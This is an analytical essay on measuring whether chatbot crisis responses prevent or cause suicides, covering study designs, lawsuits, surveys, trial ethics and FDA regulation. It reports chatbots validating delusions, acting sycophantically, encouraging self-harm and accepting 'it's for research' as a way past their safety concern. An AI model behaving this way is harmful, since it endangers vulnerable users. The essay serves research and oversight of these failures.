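If a company introduces a crisis feature in some countries before others, a difference-in-differences design can compare how suicide rates change in the two groups. This removes fixed differences between countries and any trend they share, but it assumes that rates in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful if the company starts with the countries where it faces the most pressure over safety. The effect may also be too small to detect. If two countries each have 5,000 suicides a year and the feature prevents 2% of those in one of them, the difference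 is 100 deaths, but chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 140.

*Socio-Spatial Patterns of Suicide Mortality in the United States* (2026) used a similar approach to study state laws that let courts temporarily restrict someone's access to lethal means. It compared each county with itself over time, after removing changes common to all counties in a given year. The laws were associated with 0.55 fewer suicides per 100,000 people (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.00).

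Suicide rates were also lower in counties whose residents had more social ties to places with such a law, regardless of their own state's law. If that reflects an effect of the laws, they also affected the states used as a comparison group. The effects of a chatbot release could spread similarly, for example if people in one country share a chatbot's advice with relatives in another.

### Working back from deaths

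A case-control study compares people who have died by suicide with similar people who are still alive, to see what share of each group had received the crisis response. If half of all users had seen a banner, a study with four living people for each death would need about 790 deaths to detect a 20% reduction. Researchers would then have to examine about 3,900 chat histories instead of hundreds of thousands. The study would still depend on that many deaths having occurred and on researchers finding them in death records.

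When a study compares users who died by suicide with living users, the living group must represent the users among whom the deaths occurred, and the chat records must be equally complete for both groups. Relatives might hand over a dead person's full history, while living users might delete their worst conversations or refuse to share them. The dead would then appear to have received more crisis responses because more of their conversations were available.

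Case-control studies, which start from outcomes and look back at exposure, don't remove confounding by severity either. In the opening example, a case-control study of attempts would find that people who attempted suicide had 1.87 times the odds of having seen the banner. To address this, researchers would need to match each person who died with living users who had written equally alarming messages at about the same time.

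### Comparing people with themselves

Some designs compare different periods in the same person's life, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a long history of mental illness. Things that change can still bias the comparison. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, and the same crisis can trigger both a chatbot's crisis banner and a suicide attempt.

Comparing the weeks before people see a banner with the weeks after is also misleading when the outcome is death. Everyone who sees a banner is alive at the time, so every death falls in the weeks after, and even a banner with no effect would appear to increase deaths.

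A case-crossover study avoids this by looking only backwards from the death. Suppose that, of 200 people who died, 60 saw a banner in their last week but not in an earlier comparison week, and 20 saw one in the comparison week but not in the last. The ratio of 60 to 20 means that the estimated risk is three times as high in weeks with a banner, more likely because people wrote about suicide more often as their condition worsened than because the banner harmed them. The design would suit attempts better than deaths, because researchers could also use the weeks afterwards for comparison, but an attempt may itself change how someone uses the chatbot.

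### Studies of whole populations

No published study appears to have related chatbot use or a chatbot's release to a population's rates of suicide or self-harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* selected 119 articles from 3,137 and sorted them into five categories, none of which covers suicide rates. The categories include tests of chatbots' replies and articles about "AI psychosis".

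A study comparing suicide rates before and after chatbots became available would be hard to interpret in the United States, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four months after the 988 crisis line opened. Suicides among young Americans then stayed below the level that Patel and colleagues had projected from earlier trends. The same analysis starting from ChatGPT's release would probably find a similar gap, and someone could credit the chatbot with saving thousands of lives. Neither analysis could separate the chatbot's effect from the crisis line's.

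The largest relevant search of medical records comes from Denmark. Researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal ideation or an eating disorder. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

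Staff recorded chatbot use only when they learned of it and thought it worth noting, so dividing 38 by 54,000 doesn't give the risk of harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, expects that many more cases went undetected and thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase in such notes over time. The researchers emphasise that they didn't show a direct causal link, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classified the study as an event in which chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides.

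### Turning reports into signals

Drug regulators have long worked with evidence of this kind. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and regulators look for drugs and symptoms that are reported together unusually often. They treat such a pattern, called a signal, as a reason to investigate, not as an estimate of risk.

One common calculation compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular problem with the same share for other drugs. Applied to chatbots, with assumed numbers, 40 of 400 reports about one product might describe it accepting a user's claim that a dangerous question was for research, compared with 25 of 1,000 reports about other products:

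(40 / 400) / (25 / 1,000) = 4

The problem makes up four times as large a share of the first product's reports. That product's users may encounter the problem more often, or a news story may have prompted people to report it.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues present their evidence as an early signal in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). They had no surveillance data, so they analysed forms that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and unusable answers, they had 95 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report.

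Four reports described a death by suicide, three described an attempt and 11 described suicidal ideation. Another 102 reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs.

Some patterns in the reports probably come from the questions on the forms. Isolation appeared in 84% of relatives' reports and 31% of first-hand reports, but the relatives' form included a direct question about it. That form had no question about whether the chatbot encouraged harm. Twenty first-hand reports described such encouragement, compared with only one of the others. The relatives' form also had no question about how the chatbot responded to suicidal thoughts, so we can learn little about crisis responses from the four deaths.

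In most reports that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and also introduced memory across chats. They add that the concentration of reports in this period may just reflect growing use. The form also opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report something recent. The timing is a good reason to examine the logs from those months, but it isn't enough to show that the update caused the harm.

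### Deaths in lawsuits, inquests and the press

A single case can show a failure in more detail than any survey, especially when the chat log survives. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI after his death in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. If those counts are right, the systems detected the risk at least some of the time, and the important question is what the product did afterward.

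OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described years of suicidal thoughts before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' counts could be correct. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give harmful replies, and someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts can still be harmed by them. The log can't show whether he would have lived if the replies had been different.

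At an inquest reported by The Guardian (2026), the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that ChatGPT had shown some concern about why the person was asking certain questions, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". The person got around the concern by saying the questions were for research. Similarly, in the simulated test, Ash gave more harmful replies when a prompt mentioned a presentation.

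Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in 2025. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people. But without ChatGPT, Sophie might have told nobody and left no record of what she was going through.

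Once a case has revealed a failure, developers can test for it elsewhere. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 documented cases, three of them about suicide, into 2,160 simulated scenarios for four models. A model judge rated 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. The researchers built every scenario around a known kind of harm, so this figure doesn't show how often chatbots harm real users. To estimate how common a failure is, a company could look for it in a random sample of real flagged conversations. For example, if ChatGPT accepted "it's for research" as an excuse in 40 of 2,000 sampled conversations, the rate among flagged conversations would be about 2%.

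### Why counting cases doesn't give a rate

By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* shows that only some of these concern suicides. The count also leaves out families who never find the chat log or who, like Rottenberg's parents, choose not to sue.

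Counts can also be too high, because several documents may describe the same evidence. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, but they shared lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Drug regulators look for duplicate reports for the same reason.

Press coverage has this problem on a larger scale. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. They report suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the 61 must be articles, since there were only 36 distinct cases. A death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. More than half of the articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents.

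The source of the reports also affects who appears to be at risk. Most of the high-profile suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But only 13 of Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports were about someone under 18, and the median age was 35. Newspapers and lawyers may be more interested in teenagers' deaths, while adults may be more likely to find a support group's website. Neither source shows which age group is at greater risk.

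A rising number of reports is equally hard to interpret. The same framework cites estimates that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so reports could have risen sixfold without any change in the risk to each user.

The framework also cites an estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, which would be 153 million people. If they died by suicide at roughly the national rate of 15 per 100,000, about 23,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would have discussed suicide with it beforehand. A death after such a conversation therefore isn't by itself evidence that ChatGPT raised the risk, and investigators need to examine what the chatbot wrote. In a total that large, hundreds of deaths that ChatGPT contributed to or prevented could also go unnoticed.

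A survey at least has a known number of respondents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm. That seems high given that Transluce found recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The adolescents may have used older models or companion apps, counted ambiguous replies as encouragement, or not answered seriously. Researchers could check by asking some of them to share the conversations.

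### Reports of benefit

People also report that chatbots have helped them through suicidal crises, and these reports deserve the same weight as reports of harm. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Three-quarters said their conversations were helpful often or very often, and 3% said they were harmful that often. For 107 participants, keeping themselves safe when they felt an urge to self-harm or attempt suicide was a high priority, and 65 of them said AI helped with this often or almost every time.

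In the same survey, 54% of participants said a chatbot had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. This rose to 67% among those with active suicidal thoughts and 90% among the 21 who had recently been psychiatric inpatients. Chatbots may give worse replies to people at higher risk, or these people may have more conversations in which such replies are possible. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others, so a company that tracked only average satisfaction would miss the difference in harm.

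Nearly nine in ten participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, but those who received it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). This could mean that chatbots should recommend contacting friends more often, or that they already suggest it mostly to people who have mentioned having friends and suggest professional help mostly to people in a worse state, which would again be confounding by severity. Random assignment could distinguish these explanations.

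The survey can't establish how many attempts AI prevented, for the same reasons as the interviews with callers to the American crisis line. Participants also had to remember up to a year of conversations, and people who tried a chatbot once, found it useless and forgot about it were less likely to take part.

Comparing reports of harm with reports of benefit doesn't reliably show whether a chatbot saves lives on balance. Suppose one chatbot contributes to 50 deaths a year and prevents 200, while another contributes to 50 and prevents ten. The first reduces deaths by 150 on balance and the second increases them by 40, but both could lead to the same lawsuits and inquests. A death leaves a record that relatives, coroners and journalists can examine. When a chatbot prevents a death, the only evidence may be the person's own judgment of whether it helped, which could be wrong either way.

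## What ethics permits and requires

A company can change its chatbot's crisis reply for every user overnight, usually without asking anyone. If it instead gives the new reply to a random half of users and counts suicide attempts, it is doing research on people who would normally have a right to decide whether to take part. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to make that decision, and asking could delay help. But without the study, the same person still gets an untested reply. Saltz and Leibowicz write that chatbots serve as de facto mental health support for millions of people but lack the clinical validation this role demands.

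### When experts disagree about what is best

Researchers usually justify random assignment by clinical equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman, who proposed this standard in 1987, thought individual clinicians could prefer one option as long as informed experts disagreed among themselves.

Equipoise requires disagreement about the two policies that a trial compares. DistressBench's clinicians agreed barely more than chance about which replies they would send, but this doesn't establish equipoise, because they were judging single replies and could still agree on a general policy, such as always naming a helpline.

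The hardest trial to defend would compare a helpline referral with no referral. Few experts would advise a company to withhold the number from someone who has just described a plan, even though they could reasonably doubt that a banner prevents attempts, since no randomised trial has shown it. Laws in California and New York also require companion chatbots to make referrals. A company could instead test referrals where it doesn't yet make them. If its banner appears at classifier scores above 0.70, it could add the banner for a random half of adults who score between 0.60 and 0.70. Nobody would lose a referral they would otherwise have received, though the result might not apply to people in greater danger.

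A trial comparing two forms of referral is easier to justify ethically. Koko's message seemed to increase the use of crisis services and a similar Dutch message did not, so an informed clinician could favour either a plain referral or one with added advice. Both groups would get the helpline number.

A trial that compares continuing a conversation with ending it is easier to justify if the chatbot ends it by handing the user directly to a human counsellor, because experts could more plausibly disagree about which is better. Few clinicians would defend a reply that just closes the chat, although continuing also has risks, because the chatbot may say something harmful or take the place of a person who could help. The disagreement among experts could end during the trial if the model improves, so researchers would need to check after each update whether it still exists.

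Some ethicists reject equipoise as the test. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that it wrongly applies a doctor's duties to researchers. The University of Washington's *Participants At Risk of Suicide* also distinguishes the two roles. Clinicians have a duty to treat, while researchers must protect participants from the risks of the research and keep those risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. On this view, a trial could include an option that most experts think is slightly worse if the added risk is small, but this makes little practical difference when the possible harm is death.

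### Ways to handle consent

| Approach | When users decide | Who is missing from the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance opt-in | Before any crisis | People who decline or ignore the invitation |
| Consent after the crisis | Once they have recovered | People who died, left or refused |
| Waiver by an ethics board | They don't, unless they can opt out | Few or none |
| Terms of service | When they sign up | Few or none |

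Asking people to opt in beforehand gives them the most control. The main American guidance, the National Institute of Mental Health's *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, advises researchers to explain that joining a study won't protect anyone from future suicidal behaviour. ISCTM, a society for clinical trial researchers, describes further safeguards in its slides on enrolling people in crisis. Participants consent separately to different procedures and take a short quiz to check their understanding. An advocate from outside the research team witnesses the consent and checks in with them during the trial.

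A chatbot company could use a similar quiz and remind participants every few months how to leave the study. But people who trust the company enough to join may also respond better to its chatbot, so the results might not apply to other users.

Asking for consent after the crisis lets people think more clearly, but they have already received the chatbot's reply and can refuse only further use of their data. Those who died can't answer, and those who did badly may be more likely to refuse, so leaving both groups out could make a harmful reply look safe.

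American rules allow some emergency trials without prior consent, for example in cardiac arrest. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and participants must have a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the community first. This exception fits chatbots poorly because a company could have asked its users for consent long before a crisis.

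An ethics board can also waive consent under the ordinary federal rules. Among other conditions, the research must pose no more than minimal risk, must be impracticable without the waiver, and must not harm participants' rights or welfare. The American outreach trial is a useful test of these conditions because it randomised people before contacting any of them. The argument for waiving consent was strongest for the usual-care group, who got the same care they would have had without the trial. NIMH nevertheless lists this design among its open ethical questions.

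People offered a programme in the trial could ignore the invitation, but a chatbot user can't decline a reply before reading it. The trial also showed that risk is hard to judge in advance, since its skills programme looked safe but raised self-harm by an estimated 29%. Without a trial, though, health systems could have offered the programme to everyone and never learned of the possible harm.

Waiving consent seems defensible for comparing two replies if the company could reasonably give either one to everyone, experts disagree about which is better, and users can find a plain notice and opt out. Linking chats to hospital records needs stronger permission because it would give the company new and very sensitive information about its users, whereas the health systems in the outreach trial already held their patients' medical records.

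### The disputes over Facebook and Koko

Terms of service are the easiest form of consent to obtain but also the weakest, because few people read them and nobody can refuse the research without giving up the product.

The best-known dispute concerns an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The study included 689,003 users. Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users to see whether those users' own posts would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used only about one fewer positive word per thousand.

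The researchers treated agreement to Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Critics replied that nobody had agreed to let the researchers try to alter their emotions, and that a tiny average effect could hide a larger one in people with depression. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern, saying that Facebook's practices might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

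The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others defended the experiment. They argued that Facebook constantly changes its feed without asking users, and that punishing it for publishing a test would lead companies to do such research in secret. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues later found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone.

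That defence is strong when a company compares two crisis replies, either of which it might reasonably adopt. It is weaker for the Facebook experiment that showed users fewer positive posts, because it is unclear why Facebook would have made that change except to study its effect.

The dispute over Koko began in January 2023, when its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers who answered other users' posts could send or edit the model's drafts. Morris reported that people rated these messages more highly than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. Koko then withdrew the feature, and Morris wrote that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

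Many readers took Morris to mean that people had received the messages without knowing about the AI. Critics called this an experiment on vulnerable people without informed consent or ethical review. Morris replied that he had worded the announcement badly, that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it. He added that a university would have classed such a test as exempt from the usual consent rules.

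Much of this dispute was about what users knew, which a public protocol could have made clear beforehand. The test was also scientifically weak. Volunteers chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for easier posts, and high ratings don't show that a message reduced anyone's risk. A study that exposes people to risk but can't answer its question is hard to justify, even if participants consented.

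### When a study finds someone in danger

Researchers who ask people about suicide need a plan for responding to the answers. NIMH expects them to specify how they will connect people at imminent risk with care, and who will do it. One option is a "warm transfer", in which a staff member stays on the phone while connecting the participant to a crisis line. Researchers studying young people may also need to inform parents. They should explain these procedures to participants before they join.

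The workload can be large. If 5,000 people answer a survey and 2% report a plan with intent (an assumed share), staff have 100 people to reach, preferably within hours. Staff also need to test the software, because a bug could stop an alert from reaching anyone. Participants need to know if nobody will read their answers overnight.

Researchers' duties also depend on whether they know who answered. William & Mary's *Suicidal Ideation and/or Behavior in Research Protocols* requires researchers who can link answers to a participant to explain how they will contact that person to assess the risk. All participants should get a list of places to seek help. Researchers who run an anonymous survey have no duty to contact participants, but they can't follow them up or link their answers to hospital records.

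Help given to keep participants safe can also make a trial's effect harder to detect. Suppose that 3% of users attempt suicide in a year after the old reply and 2.4% after the new one. Researchers then add safety calls for both groups, which prevent many of the same attempts as the new reply, and the rates fall to 2.4% and 2.2%. Fewer people are harmed, but the trial now has to record about 4,100 attempts, rather than 630, to detect the difference. NIMH points out that better protection therefore means enrolling more people, which exposes more of them to the study's risks.

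Withholding help to keep the trial small would be wrong. Researchers can limit the problem by surveying only a random sample and using hospital and death records for everyone else. They should use the same survey, threshold and response for both groups, and report how often each group needed a safety call.

Emergency intervention can do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress and may suffer undue harm in the mental health system. Many Koko users were reluctant to contact crisis services because they didn't want anyone to call the police. If police were sent automatically whenever the classifier in the first section's example flagged someone, most visits would be to people with no plan or intent. A staff member should therefore try to speak to the person first, and call emergency services only if the danger seems immediate. Even this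 policy will deter some people from joining, possibly those who confide only in a chatbot.

### Monitoring, minors and privacy

An ethics board approves a study but usually won't notice if one group is doing worse. NIMH gives that task to an independent monitoring board like the one described earlier. In a suicide trial, attempts are both an expected event and the main outcome, so the protocol has to specify which ones staff must report immediately. The company shouldn't choose which results the monitoring board sees, because it has a financial interest in them.

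To join a trial, minors normally need a parent's permission as well as their own agreement. This rule protects them, but a trial that follows it will miss teenagers who hide their suicidal thoughts from their parents, and an invitation could reveal those thoughts. American rules let an ethics board waive parental permission in some cases, such as research on neglected or abused children. Starting with adults is reasonable because fewer minors would be exposed to a reply that turned out to be harmful. Never studying teenagers would be harder to justify while chatbots keep answering them.

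Since October 2017, studies funded by the National Institutes of Health that collect identifiable, sensitive information have automatically received a Certificate of Confidentiality. With a certificate, researchers generally don't have to hand over participants' data in court. It would help protect the file linking chats to health records, but probably not the copies of conversations that the chatbot company keeps for its own business.

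### The cost of leaving people out

The simplest way to avoid these duties is to exclude people at risk. Of the 469 depression trials that Miguel and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Assessment of suicidality in trials of psychological interventions for depression*, 251 excluded them. Only 12 of the 45 trials that assessed suicide at all measured suicidal ideation or risk as an outcome.

Across 11 of these 12 trials, therapy reduced suicidal ideation and risk by an average of 0.31 standard deviations immediately after treatment. According to The Mental Elf's *The great unknown?*, two studies that focused on suicide accounted for most of this effect, and without them it was no longer statistically significant. After 469 trials, researchers still can't say with confidence whether ordinary therapy for depression reduces suicidal thoughts, and trials of therapy chatbots are repeating this pattern.

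Excluding these people from a trial protects them from its risks, but they may still receive the treatment once it is in use. *Webinar Follow-up*, from PRIM&R, an organisation for research ethics professionals, argues against excluding them unnecessarily. The FDA's 2018 draft guidance on depression drugs also advised that trials need not systematically exclude patients with a history of suicidal ideation and behaviour.

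Ethics boards often worry that asking people about suicide will harm them, but a 2018 meta-analysis that NIMH cites supports the reassuring evidence described earlier. That evidence doesn't show that an untested chatbot reply is safe.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health conditions. The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy, rather than general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

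The FDA's digital health advisers wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list and as few exclusions as possible, according to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The Therabot trial described earlier met neither standard. The advisers also asked for data on how often a device misses a safety event, and for clinicians to supervise early studies. After a device goes on sale, they wanted companies to monitor it for changes in performance, signs of overuse and reports of harm.

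For versions available without a prescription, panel members favoured long trials run by independent investigators, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). They also called for large trials in children, run by specialists. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the panel hesitated to recommend such a device for people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight.

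Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that products sold for general wellbeing can remain low-risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her objection applies equally to general-purpose chatbots, since their makers can't control when a user becomes suicidal.

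In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The paper is not guidance and doesn't change any rules. The law firm Covington estimated in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that a formal policy could be months or years away. It also noted that the paper leaves open which products count as devices, so ChatGPT's crisis response may never come under such a policy.

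The FDA asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. For crisis responses, that would be unwise unless the monitoring includes suicide attempts. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three methods: repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sampled conversations and checks for declining performance. These could find a bad reply but would miss harm from one that looks good to experts.

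### Whether companies must study their responses and publish the results

Chatbot companies arguably have a duty to study their crisis responses because they decide what people in crisis read, profit from the product, and are the only ones who can randomise its replies or see who received which one. If they don't look for harm, it is hard for anyone else to find it.

Publishing results matters because other companies may be using the same response. The outreach researchers published their unfavourable result, so developers of similar programmes can learn from it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, requires researchers to make public all results, including negative and inconclusive ones. Participants also accept a trial's risks partly so that others can benefit from its findings.

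Sharing results is especially useful when events are rare. Suppose four companies test the same change, which reduces attempts by 20%, and each records 160 attempts. Each company would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect, but pooling their data would raise the chance to about 81%. If only companies that found a statistically significant benefit published their results, each would report a reduction of at least 27% rather than the true 20%.

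The strongest argument against compulsory publication is that it could discourage research. OpenAI already faces dozens of lawsuits, and a company might reasonably fear that families' lawyers would use unfavourable trial results against it. If the law required publication only from companies that run trials, the safest choice would be to run none. The law would therefore also need to require research, at least on the largest products.

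Companies could also object that the public will misread the results, for example by blaming a banner for suicide attempts among the high-risk users who see it. That risk is a good reason to publish randomised results with confidence intervals instead of raw counts, but it doesn't justify keeping the results secret. Detailed accounts of failures could show people how to obtain dangerous replies, so companies should share them only with vetted researchers.

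Small companies have a better case for objecting to the cost of a trial, because they could never record 630 attempts. They could contribute to a shared trial or adopt a response that a larger company has tested. Cost is a weak excuse for a company whose product has hundreds of millions of users. That company could register its plan before the trial starts and commit to publishing the result by a fixed date, whatever the result is.
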